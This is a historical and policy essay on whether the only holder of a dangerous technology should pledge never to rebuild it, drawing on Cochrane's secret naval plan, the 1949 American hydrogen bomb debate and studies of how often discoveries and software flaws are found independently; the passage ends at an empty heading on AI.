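# Should the only holder of a dangerous technology promise never to rebuild it? Secrecy, reinvention and deterrence

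## The choice facing the only holder of a dangerous technology

Sometimes a state, a laboratory or an inventor is the sole holder of a dangerous technology. The holder has to decide what to do with it, knowing that the decision will also affect its rivals, meaning anyone else, hostile or not, who might build the same thing. One option is renunciation, which means giving up a technology one has, or declining to build one within reach, perhaps with a promise never to build it again. Scientists recommended renunciation in 1949, when they advised the American government against developing the hydrogen bomb, and President Nixon chose it in 1969, when he gave up American biological weapons. An older and much smaller case is a better introduction, because one man guarded the secret for nearly fifty years and a series of official advisers left opinions on it.

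### Cochrane's secret war plan

Thomas Cochrane (1775–1860), later tenth Earl of Dundonald, was a British naval officer known for beating much larger ships. In 1812 he gave the Prince Regent a secret plan for destroying fleets and taking coastal forts at little cost. A popular account by HistoryNet describes old hulks packed with explosives to wreck ships at anchor, and others carrying burning sulphur, whose fumes would drive a garrison out of its fort. Cochrane later added a smoke screen. He had made some small experiments, but he held only an untried design.

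The Prince referred the plan to a secret panel of his brother the Duke of York, the admirals Keith and Exmouth, and the two Congreves, one of whom had invented the Congreve rocket. According to *The Life of Thomas, Lord Cochrane, Tenth Earl of Dundonald, Vol. II* (1869), a biography by Cochrane's son and Fox Bourne, the panel called the method infallible and irresistible. Cochrane remembered the panel also warning that disclosure might endanger Britain's colonies. HistoryNet's claim that the panel rejected the plan for fear that an enemy would copy it is probably too strong. Cochrane recalled that Lord Melville, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted to carry out part of the plan against the French fleet at Toulon, and that the project lapsed because of its cost and the Admiralty's dislike of him. The comments Congreve and Keith wrote at the time, which would be better evidence than either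 account, survive in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Various papers and correspondence from Lord Cochrane, mainly from 1812*.

Cochrane refused Melville's offer of a small trial at Toulon because he feared that a small success would show the French how to do the same to Britain on a large scale. The Duke of Wellington, who also examined the plan, accepted its power but objected that "two could play at that game". Cochrane replied, in an 1840 letter printed in Cochrane and Fox Bourne, that only the side that understood the game first could win it.

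Suspicion of France led the Admiralty to appoint a new committee in 1846, made up of Sir Thomas Hastings, Sir John Burgoyne and Lieutenant-Colonel Colquhoun. By Cochrane's account, they looked for a trial that would satisfy the public without giving away the secret, and could not find one. Their report of January 1847 has the clearest statement of the argument that using a weapon teaches others how it works. The officers were willing to assume that the plan was as destructive as its inventor claimed, but wrote that Britain could not keep that power to itself because "its first employment would develop both its principle and application" ("develop" here means "reveal"). They advised keeping the destructive parts concealed for a separate reason, that these did not accord with civilised warfare. They were content to see the smoke screen used when an occasion arose, although they thought that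 using it would instruct an enemy just as surely. The committee therefore does not seem to have thought the argument decisive by itself.

In 1854, when Britain was at war with Russia, Cochrane, in his late seventies, offered to take the island fortress of Kronstadt. A committee of three naval officers and Burgoyne considered the offer and put questions to the scientist Michael Faraday. In *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854*, Faraday answered that the proposal was correct in theory, but that he could not judge whether it would work at the necessary scale because there was so little relevant experience. He added that defenders who knew or guessed what was coming could give their men respirators. The committee copied nearly all of this into its report and advised against the scheme. Sir James Graham, now First Lord, told Cochrane that its members thought experiments "inexpedient" in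 present circumstances. Some months later, Cochrane guessed that the word might cover a moral objection or a fear that disclosure would harm Britain's own security. Neither Faraday's letter nor Graham's summary supports this guess, and doubt about whether the scheme would work is enough to explain the committee's advice.

Lord Palmerston, who became prime minister in 1855, consulted more scientists. According to Hansard (*HC Deb 10 May 1855 vol 138 c295*), he told the Commons that Faraday and two other professors, Playfair and Graham, had seen the plan, and he asked what advantage there could be in discussing it. He would agree only to a small trial at Sevastopol, under two engineer officers whom Cochrane was to instruct. Cochrane wanted his son to conduct the trial, and the project collapsed. The details stayed secret until 1908, when Palmerston's correspondence appeared in print, according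 to HistoryNet.

### Five options

A government with such a plan in its files can do one of five things.

1. It can keep the technology secret, hiding how it works and if possible that it exists. Britain did this with Cochrane's papers.
2. It can keep the technology openly. The usual reason is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by the threat of retaliation.
3. It can place the technology under shared control, giving allies or an international body a say over its use. Nobody seems to have suggested this for Cochrane's plan.
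4. It can give the technology up and keep a right to rebuild. A promise that goes with this option is a conditional pledge: it lapses if a rival builds the technology.
5. It can give the technology up for ever, with an unconditional pledge never to build or rebuild it, whatever others do.

Secrecy and deterrence conflict, because a threat deters only people who know about it. The Russian government is very unlikely to have feared Cochrane's weapon, which it knew about, if at all, from the old admiral's letters to the newspapers. Cochrane came to see this problem, and near the end of his life he argued that Britain should let the world know it was ready to use his plans against aggression. He also wondered whether publishing the plans might do more good than hiding them.

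How far the last two options differ in practice depends on rebuild time, which is how long a holder who had given up the technology would need to get it back. For Cochrane's plan this was presumably short, because anyone who remembered the idea could have assembled the old ships and common materials it required. A British promise to give it up would therefore have been little more than a statement of intent. If a technology needs special factories or rare materials, rebuilding it after it has been dismantled can take years. It can take longer still if much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not fully capture. Even Cochrane's simple scheme may have needed some of this. He declined to teach his method to engineer officers because he doubted that they would understand how to apply it, and the 1854 committee, while rejecting the plan, said that nobody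 was better suited to lead such an attack. Any such skill was lost when he died in 1860, though his papers survived.

### How a technology spreads, and what a pledge can change

Rivals can come to have the same technology by three routes, and in practice the routes overlap.

An existence proof is the knowledge that a thing can be built, gained from seeing or hearing that someone has built it. It spares a rival the worry of spending years on something impossible. Britain gave away little knowledge of this kind. Newspaper readers of the 1840s and 1850s knew that Cochrane had a secret plan and that he thought it irresistible, but an inventor's praise of his own invention is weak evidence. Using the plan to take a fortress in an afternoon would have been strong evidence. It would also have shown how the plan worked, because hulks and sulphur smoke are easy to recognise, which is why the 1847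 officers could speak of the principle and its application together. Someone who sees a more complicated weapon used learns that it works, but still has to do most of the work of developing it.

A leak is any transfer of the holder's own knowledge, whether by theft, espionage, publication or departing staff. Cochrane was an especially dangerous departing employee. The navy dismissed him after his conviction in a Stock Exchange fraud case, and he then commanded the fleets of Chile, Brazil and Greece while knowing a secret that all of them could have used. He had promised the Prince Regent silence, and by every account he kept the promise. Most of those accounts come from him or his family, and he had an interest in the story because he offered his long silence as proof that he could never have committed the fraud. However, the 1847 committee independently credited him with keeping the secret.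 Late in life he suspected that the government had already revealed his plans to the French when Britain and France exchanged military ideas as allies during the war with Russia, but he offered no proof.

Independent reinvention means arriving at the same technology without the first holder's plans, materials or staff. Others could think of the general idea behind the sulphur ships without seeing Cochrane's plan. Stephenson's *Stink Vessels* mentions several cases from before the plan was published in 1908: a proposal by Playfair for a different poisonous chemical during the Crimean War, several schemes from the American Civil War, threats of chemical destruction at the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and Japanese use of poisonous smoke at Port Arthur. Playfair is an imperfect example, because Palmerston's government had shown Cochrane's plan to a Professor Playfair, and if this was the same man,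 his thinking may not have been wholly separate. The other cases are harder to attribute to Cochrane. The order of events is not evidence that anyone in 1915 had learnt from him, though HistoryNet sets the 1908 publication next to the gas attacks of the First World War. On Stephenson's account, people were held back by the difficulty of using such weapons on a large scale, which British secrecy did not affect.

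A pledge affects some of these routes much more than others. It can do most to withhold the existence proof, provided that the holder makes it before anyone has seen the technology work. In 1812, a promise not to test or use Cochrane's ships would have kept rivals from getting the one piece of evidence they lacked, which was proof that the ships worked. After a successful attack on Toulon, the same promise would have been too late, because rivals would already have had that proof.

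A pledge never to rebuild the technology affects leaks only indirectly. Closing a programme leaves fewer people at work on it and less material to steal, but it also sends trained staff to look for other jobs, and any documents the holder keeps can still be published later, as happened in 1908. A pledge cannot stop a foreign chemist from having the same idea independently; it can only change how much his government wants to spend on it. A government that starts a programme because it fears the holder may lose interest once the fear has gone, but one that wants the weapon for its own reasons has no cause to stop and may welcome the lack of competition.

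### The dispute over restraint

People who favour restraint think that rivals would build the technology largely because of the holder. The holder shows that it can be done and gives other states a motive, since they do not like to be at its mercy. Without that example and motive, the technology may stay unbuilt for a long time. The case is strongest when the holder is already ahead by ordinary means. Britain in 1847 had more warships than France could match, so a cheap way of destroying warships would sooner or later have been worth more to France than to Britain. On this reasoning, Wellington's remark was sensible even if everything Cochrane said about his plan was true.

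Opponents reply that this exaggerates the holder's importance. Rivals have their own scientists and their own quarrels, so they will develop the technology anyway and then find the holder unarmed. Cochrane made this argument in 1847 in response to the committee's moral objections. He told the First Lord that the French were already adopting explosive shells that could burn British ships with their crews, and that his own methods would be justified against such batteries. He also thought that his weapon would shorten wars or frighten nations out of starting them. The argument also has a defensive version, which seems to apply to copied inventions as much as to new ones. The respirators that Faraday mentioned help only people who have thought about the attack beforehand, and a country that stops thinking about a weapon may stop thinking about protection from it.

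Some of this disagreement is about what would follow the weapon's first use. Cochrane believed that one blow would settle a war, so it hardly mattered what the enemy learnt from it. The 1847 committee assumed that there would be a later war, by which time the enemy would have learnt from the first. They could therefore have given opposite advice even if both were right about the weapon.

The rest depends on quantities that nobody in the Cochrane affair tried to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would need twenty years to build the technology on its own, that seeing it work would cut this to five, and that the holder could rebuild it in one. Renunciation then delays the rival by up to fifteen years, and the holder risks at most a year without the weapon while a rival has it, provided it notices the rival's success at once. Now suppose that the rival is two years away whatever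 the holder does, and that rebuilding would take five. The same promise then causes no delay and leaves the holder exposed for three years even if it starts to rebuild on the day it gives the technology up, or for five if it waits until the rival has finished. A conditional pledge helps only if the holder finds out in time that the condition has been met, and a rival with a secret programme has every reason to prevent this.

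## What a successful test teaches rivals: the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 a committee of American scientists met to advise on whether the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be made as large as its owner can deliver. The United States had been the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union, which had spied on the American project, tested its own. Nobody yet had a hydrogen bomb, so for the Americans, renouncing it meant choosing not to build a weapon that seemed within reach. Most of the committee favoured this, partly because they thought an American success would help the Soviet Union build one too.

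### What a rival gains from an existence proof

Most obviously, a successful test shows rivals that a hydrogen bomb can work. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, wrote that only an actual test would show whether a given design worked. It might take many tests to find a workable model, or to establish that there was none.

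This doubt nearly ended the American programme. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Enrico Fermi calculated that the existing design would probably fail. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate, quotes a memorandum by the physicist Hans Bethe, who thought these results would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Only the stubbornness of Edward Teller, the weapon's chief advocate, kept the work going until he and Ulam found a quite different design in early 1951. A Soviet physicist who met the same discouraging results after an American test would have known there was a way round them.

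Even a partial demonstration helped the Americans themselves. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quotes Teller on a fusion experiment of spring 1951. Teller thought that without it, he and his colleagues would not have had the confidence to go on choosing among their speculative ideas.

A rival's scientists also have to persuade somebody to pay, which is easier once another country has succeeded. The closest evidence comes from the American side. Teller recalled that three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on the Super from 1947 to 1949. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, President Truman approved a project estimated to cost $100–200 million. The Soviet test gave no evidence that a fusion bomb would work, but it frightened American officials enough to fund the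 project. A holder that avoids testing withholds proof that the weapon works, but its rivals may find the money for other reasons.

Finally, a test in the open air leaves debris that other countries can collect. The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test this way, when one of its aircraft picked up radioactive material over the North Pacific. Debris may also contain evidence about the kind of device that produced it. If it does, a rival can learn something about how the device was made, as well as that it can be made, though how much it learns depends on its instruments and chemists.

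A government can give away a weaker version of the same knowledge by talking. The editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* decided not to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb in case it encouraged the Soviet Union to start work on one. Bethe feared that a public controversy would have that effect. The commission was less worried. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman, its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), reported that the commissioners agreed the general principles were too well known for public discussion to release any secrets. They thought that the Soviet Union already knew the ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the United States. If they were right, a pledge could conceal little except whether the ideas worked.

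### The committee's advice

Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. None would endorse an all-out programme, and all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon. But they wrote that an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They asked for more effort on atomic bombs for the battlefield and strongly favoured continuing work on the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion. American laboratories would therefore have kept learning about fusion under the pledge, which would have shortened the time needed to build the Super if the government changed its mind.

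The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce a super bomb, because its use would slaughter civilians on a vast scale and its power had no natural limit. They added that everyone would be much better off if nobody showed the weapon to be feasible until world opinion changed, a condition slightly at odds with "never". They hoped to set an example but did not claim that the Soviet Union would follow it. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a super bomb.

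In a separate opinion, Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to declare that it was wrong to begin developing such a weapon, and to invite all nations to join in a solemn pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could very probably detect a cheater's tests. They too counted on atomic bombs to retaliate against any country that built or used a Super.

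The main report describes this second position as conditional on the Soviet response to a proposal. That is stricter than the usual conditional pledge, which lapses only when a rival builds the technology, and Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if Moscow refused to sign. Galison and Bernstein find both opinions incomplete. All eight members said that atomic bombs were a sufficient answer to a Soviet Super. If so, it is hard to see why Fermi and Rabi needed Soviet agreement. If not, the majority's promise was unsafe. The committee had one weekend and did not fully debate this problem.

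Oppenheimer was more confident about Soviet behaviour in conversation than the majority was in writing. The physicist Luis Alvarez later testified that Oppenheimer said over lunch on the Saturday that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did and would not if it did not. In December the majority endorsed a memorandum in which John Manley, the committee's secretary, argued that American development would inevitably help the Soviet effort. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was unconvinced. An associate remembered him asking how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

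The five commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, in the minority, warned Truman that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He preferred to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, wanted to renounce the bomb but review the decision early if new negotiations got nowhere. He would not have said publicly what might change the decision, because he did not want the threat of a Super hanging over the talks. He pointed out that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. That is a good argument for trying restraint first, but being easy to reverse also gives a rival less reason to trust that the restraint will last.

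Truman rejected the majority's advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not. His announcement of 31 January 1950 was popular.

### What each side tested

The table below lists the main tests that followed, with dates and yields mostly from York. The Soviet yields are approximate. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons. York uses "superbomb" only for a weapon in which a fairly small fission explosion sets off a fusion explosion as large as the designer likes.

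| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb, the size of a house |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large bomb using fission alone |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" (American name) | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | First superbomb that an aircraft could carry |
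| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Superbomb |

The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the Mike test out of the news and failed. The Soviet government could therefore know from November 1952 that the United States had produced an explosion about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own superbomb three years later.

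### York's three histories

After the government declassified most of the committee's report in 1974, York used these dates to ask what would have happened if Truman had accepted the committee's advice. He compared the actual history with two invented ones. In both, the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs and working on the booster. York assumed that this restraint would not influence the Soviet Union, which tests Joe 4 in August 1953, as it really did.

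In York's "most probable alternative world", the first Soviet superbomb comes in 1957 or 1958. York thought the Mike test had been a powerful stimulus because it showed Soviet scientists that there was a much better way to design a hydrogen bomb than the one they tried in 1953. He added that they may well have learned how to do it by carefully analyzing the test's fallout. Without either kind of help, they would probably have needed some more years.

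In the "worst plausible alternative world", this benefit disappears because the Soviet Union tests its superbomb in November 1955, as it actually did, even without the stimulus.

The United States responds the same way in both cases. It detects Joe 4, recognises at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear, and starts a large crash programme. If that programme took as long as the real one, the American superbomb would arrive in April 1956. York expected it to go somewhat faster, because by 1953 the Americans would have had three more years of theory, some experimental results from the booster, and electronic computers that were only just coming into use when they planned Mike. He put the first American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

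In the worst case, then, the two countries would have developed the superbomb within a few months of each other. York argued that a few months would not have mattered, since going from a prototype to a significant number of weapons typically takes several years, and the United States had the greater production capacity. Even if the Soviet Union had got well ahead, the American stock of fission bombs, with King for the few targets that needed it, would have kept the United States safe. He concluded that the nuclear balance would have held even in the worst plausible case, and that in the most probable one the United States would still have had a substantial lead.

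He also described a happier possibility, to which he gave much less than an even chance. The ideas behind the superbomb might have been delayed until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power. Both were more interested in arms limitation than their predecessors, and they might have agreed to stop there.

In York's counterfactual, the United States keeps its promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb only until the Soviet Joe 4 test in August 1953. The majority had asked for an unqualified commitment, under which the United States would not have started a programme even after Joe 4 and the Soviet superbomb. York's reassuring dates therefore apply only to a conditional pledge that lapses when the rival tests something well short of the forbidden weapon. His only argument for the unconditional pledge is that fission bombs would have been enough.

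The dates also depend on a warning. Joe 4 gave the United States more than two years' notice of the Soviet superbomb, but a rival does not have to test an intermediate design. In early August 1953 Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that a long gap in Soviet testing might mean the Soviet Union was jumping directly to thermonuclear weapons. If it had done so successfully, its first visible fusion test might have been the superbomb of November 1955. An American programme that began then and took as long as the real one would have produced a superbomb in the summer of 1958. A cautious president in 1950 would therefore have had to consider a worse case than York's worst plausible one.

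On the other hand, York may have underestimated the delay in his most probable world. The real Soviet superbomb followed Mike by three years. The same interval after an American test between September 1955 and April 1956 gives a date between September 1958 and April 1959, a little later than York's estimate. His earlier date is reasonable because Soviet physicists would have had more experience by then, but it is a rough judgement.

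### How the argument stands up to Soviet evidence

York wrote without access to Soviet participants. Some of them later described the programme, and their accounts damage the committee's position more than his.

Andrei Sakharov, one of the principal designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his security chief Beria already understood what the new weapon could do, and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick, weakness or stupidity, and pressed on regardless. Sakharov did not take part in Stalin's decisions, but he worked under Beria, and as a later dissident he had no wish to make American scientists look naive. His testimony is strong evidence against what Oppenheimer told Alvarez at lunch. It does not count against York's two main histories, because York had assumed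 Soviet defiance from the start. It is also little help in judging York's happier possibility, since Stalin died in March 1953.

The claim about fallout has less support. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that debris from Mike had given Soviet scientists the decisive clue. Soviet participants denied it. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that his country could not yet collect and analyse fallout well enough in 1952. Sakharov remembered that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Soviet scientists had a motive to deny the claim, because scientists like credit for their own discoveries. However, Sakharov's story is embarrassing for the laboratory, and the fallout theory is only inferred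 from what good chemists could have learnt. It seems safer to assume that the debris from Mike taught the Soviet Union little or nothing about design. A better-equipped rival might have learnt more, as the Americans did from Soviet tests.

The one remaining clue was that Mike had worked. Its effect on Soviet scientists is hard to measure because they did not change course at once. They tested a different kind of design in August 1953, and Sakharov dates the idea behind their superbomb to the spring of 1954, about a year and a half after Mike and soon after Bravo. The American successes may have persuaded them that a better design existed, or they may have reached the limits of the 1953 design and would have looked elsewhere anyway.

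Teller and Ulam reported their idea in March 1951, and the United States tested it in the Mike explosion about twenty months later. Soviet scientists took about as long to get from their own idea to a test. So if American tests saved them any time, they probably did so before the Soviet scientists had the idea, by making the search seem worthwhile.

How much time Soviet scientists saved then depends on how hard the idea was to find, and the two Americans best placed to judge disagreed. Bethe called it the result of a series of accidents and a matter of inspiration, which implies that Soviet scientists might have missed it for many years without proof that such a bomb could work. Teller thought that it had grown naturally out of earlier work and that a larger effort would have produced it sooner, perhaps as early as 1946 or 1947. If so, Soviet scientists would have found it fairly soon whatever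 the United States did. Both men also had a stake in a domestic dispute. Bethe was defending the laboratory, and later Oppenheimer, against the charge of having delayed the American bomb, and Teller was one of those who complained of delay. York's most probable world requires something between their two views, which is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out that Soviet scientists would have taken almost no longer without the American test.

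### Would the Americans have kept the promise?

York also assumed that American restraint would last for three and a half years. Galison and Bernstein chose not to pursue his counterfactual, but their account of how often the scientists changed their minds is relevant to this assumption. They divide the debate into five stages.

During the war, the leading physicists supported the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, as an obvious next step. After Hiroshima many turned against it, and in September 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the United States not to develop it. Lukewarm support returned when talks on international control failed at the end of 1946. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 split the scientists into two hostile groups. The Korean War and the Teller–Ulam design then led most of the opponents to support the bomb, at least outwardly.

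Fermi, for example, favoured the bomb in 1944, opposed it in 1945 and urged work on it in 1947. In 1949 he called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but he helped with it after Truman's decision. Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October 1949 that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, nine days before he signed the majority's opinion. In early 1950 Bethe refused to take part, but he had always said he might change his mind if war broke out or the Soviet Union seemed likely to get the bomb first, and he eventually joined.

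These changes had understandable causes, but they suggest that a pledge made in January 1950 would have been under strain almost immediately. The Korean War began five months later, and by the end of the year Chinese troops were driving back an American-led army. York thought that work on the booster would very probably have led eventually to the ideas behind the superbomb. If it had done so in 1951 or 1952, the government would have had a promising design while it was fighting a war and the pledge's authors were having doubts. Oppenheimer later said of the Teller–Ulam idea that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. If the United States had resumed work in 1951, it would have run less risk of falling behind than in York's scenario, but it would also have given the Soviet Union earlier proof that a superbomb could work.

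### The proposal to put off the first test

A panel that Acheson set up in the late spring of 1952 made one more attempt to withhold that proof. Its task was to consider long-term arms control with the Soviet Union, and its members included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American weapons research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. As Galison and Bernstein recount, the panel went further than Acheson expected. It tried to prevent Mike, which the commission had planned for that autumn, and to stop thermonuclear testing by any country. Its members reasoned that no country could develop a hydrogen bomb without a test, so a test ban would in effect ban the bomb, and that a ban was more likely to be achieved before the first explosion than after it.

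In some ways this was a better proposal than the one of 1949. A test ban is easier to check than a promise not to do research, because tests can be detected from abroad. The United States also had a design that its experts expected to work and a device in preparation. If the Soviet Union had refused the offer, or accepted it and then tested, the Americans could presumably have gone ahead within months, whereas in early 1950 they had no idea how to make a hydrogen bomb work. The disadvantage of waiting also looks small in hindsight, because a half-year delay would have left Mike well ahead of the first Soviet superbomb, even if that had still arrived in November 1955.

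The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon and the diplomatic strength they expected from it. Truman tried to move the test by a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, but the commission's advisers told him that even a brief postponement would be too wasteful. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, Moscow would probably have treated an offer that autumn as a trap. But Stalin died four months after Mike exploded, and postponing the test until the following summer would have let the United States make the offer to his successors before either side had seen a superbomb work.

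## How long independent reinvention takes

York's estimate of how long Soviet scientists would have needed without the American example rested on a single case. Sociologists have collected hundreds of cases in which people made the same discovery independently, and these seem to suggest that the only holder of a technology cannot expect to remain the only one for long.

### Discoveries made more than once

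William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They thought an invention tends to arrive once a culture has accumulated its parts, whoever puts them together. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them with exactly two discoverers. He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his reasons was that scientists often drop a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it, so many second discoveries go unrecorded.

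This is a reasonable point, but it makes the claim very hard to test. A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how many others had only one discoverer, and nobody can list the discoveries that no one has made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price modelled discovery as a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. By chance alone, two men would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three men in about 61, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. But about 368 apples would have only one man reach for them, and another 368 would have none. Merton's list therefore fits a world in which most discoveries that are made have a single discoverer, and more than a third of the available ones go unmade. It does not prove that we live in such a world, because the number of untouched apples comes entirely from Price's assumption that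 the men reach at random.

*Scooped!*, a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, tracks some of the teams that lost races to work out the structure of proteins. Biologists deposit a structure in a database before they publish it, so the records include teams that had finished when a rival published first. Being beaten reduced a team's chance of publishing only slightly, so few completed second discoveries in this field seem to go unpublished. The records still leave out teams that gave up earlier. Protein structures are also a poor guide to dangerous technologies, since everybody in the race knows that an answer exists and roughly how to look for it.

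### Two secrets in cryptography

A better comparison is a discovery that someone made in secret and others later made publicly. Cryptography has two such cases with reliable dates.

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a paper arguing that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Neither he nor his colleagues found a practical method for more than three years. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it, reportedly within a day. Malcolm Williamson found a second method in early 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, together with the equivalent of Williamson's method, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found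 the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. Outsiders thus published the idea about six years after Ellis wrote his paper, and found each working method two to four years after GCHQ did. They had the idea before they published it, since Ralph Merkle, a student in California, was already working on much the same idea in 1974.

The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted results. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and made the Data Encryption Standard, the American government's cipher, resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of it. For most of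 that time the cipher was public, and academics were studying it because they suspected the NSA of having weakened it. So outsiders can closely study a product that relies on a secret and still take more than a decade to work the secret out.

It is hard to say why one secret lasted so much longer than the other. Computer networks gave outsiders a commercial reason to want public-key cryptography, as Ellis's idea is now known, while few people outside government broke ciphers for a living. Cocks may also have been the right person to ask. Both examples probably make reinvention look faster than it is, because historians can measure the gap only after an outsider has repeated the discovery and the first discoverer has disclosed it. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are therefore left out.

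### Counting rediscovered software flaws

Independent rediscovery is easier to study in software flaws, because there are thousands of them and companies keep dated records. A government that finds a flaw in a widely used program can keep it for spying or report it to the maker, who will fix it. Keeping it is less risky if others are unlikely to find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith in the American review process that makes these decisions would seldom vote to disclose.

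Two groups published estimates in 2017. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained a private collection of 207 software flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group that finds flaws and writes code to exploit them. They checked how many had since become public through somebody else's work. CyberScoop reported that 0.87% had done so after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after fourteen years. The flaws stayed private for 6.9 years on average, although, according to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter a decade or more.

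*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records to count how many serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library were reported a second time by a different person or organisation. The first version, published in July, estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws had a second discoverer within a year. Some of the duplicates then turned out to be the same flaw reported twice by Google's automatic testing system or by one person. The corrected version, published in October, gives 340 duplicates among 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

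The table shows what these rates would imply if they stayed constant for five years.

| Estimate | Found again within a year | Found again within five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5.7% | 25% |
| Herr and colleagues, July version | 15–20% | 56–67% |
| Herr and colleagues, October version, all software | 12.7% | 49% |
| Herr and colleagues, October version, Chrome to Android | 10.8–21.9% | 44–71% |

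The last column is calculated from a constant rate, and there are good reasons to distrust it. At a constant 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found 56% of RAND's flaws after fourteen years, but they found only 40%, probably because people find the easy flaws early and leave the hard ones. The five-year figure is not meaningful for Herr and colleagues' data, because they could count duplicates only between the first report and the repair. After the repair, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month.

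Both studies probably missed rediscoveries. OpenSSL's records credit only one discoverer of Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for about three years before two groups found it within days of each other. RAND could see only the discoveries that became public, and the security blogger hboeck objected that nobody can know how many of the flaws outsiders had found without seeing everyone else's secret collections. Herr and colleagues admit, however, that their discoverers were not always independent, since a researcher who sees a colleague finding flaws in one program may look there too.

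The two groups also studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's sample resembles what an intelligence agency might hold, while Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw that two parties reported. The RAND rate seems the better starting point for a state with a carefully chosen secret, although it is best read as a minimum.

In their joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017) point out that a low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are hard to find, or that there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, a rival who has not found the holder's flaw may have another just as good. Similarly, a rival might never reinvent the holder's weapon but still build a different one that serves the same purpose.

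### What AI has done to the rates

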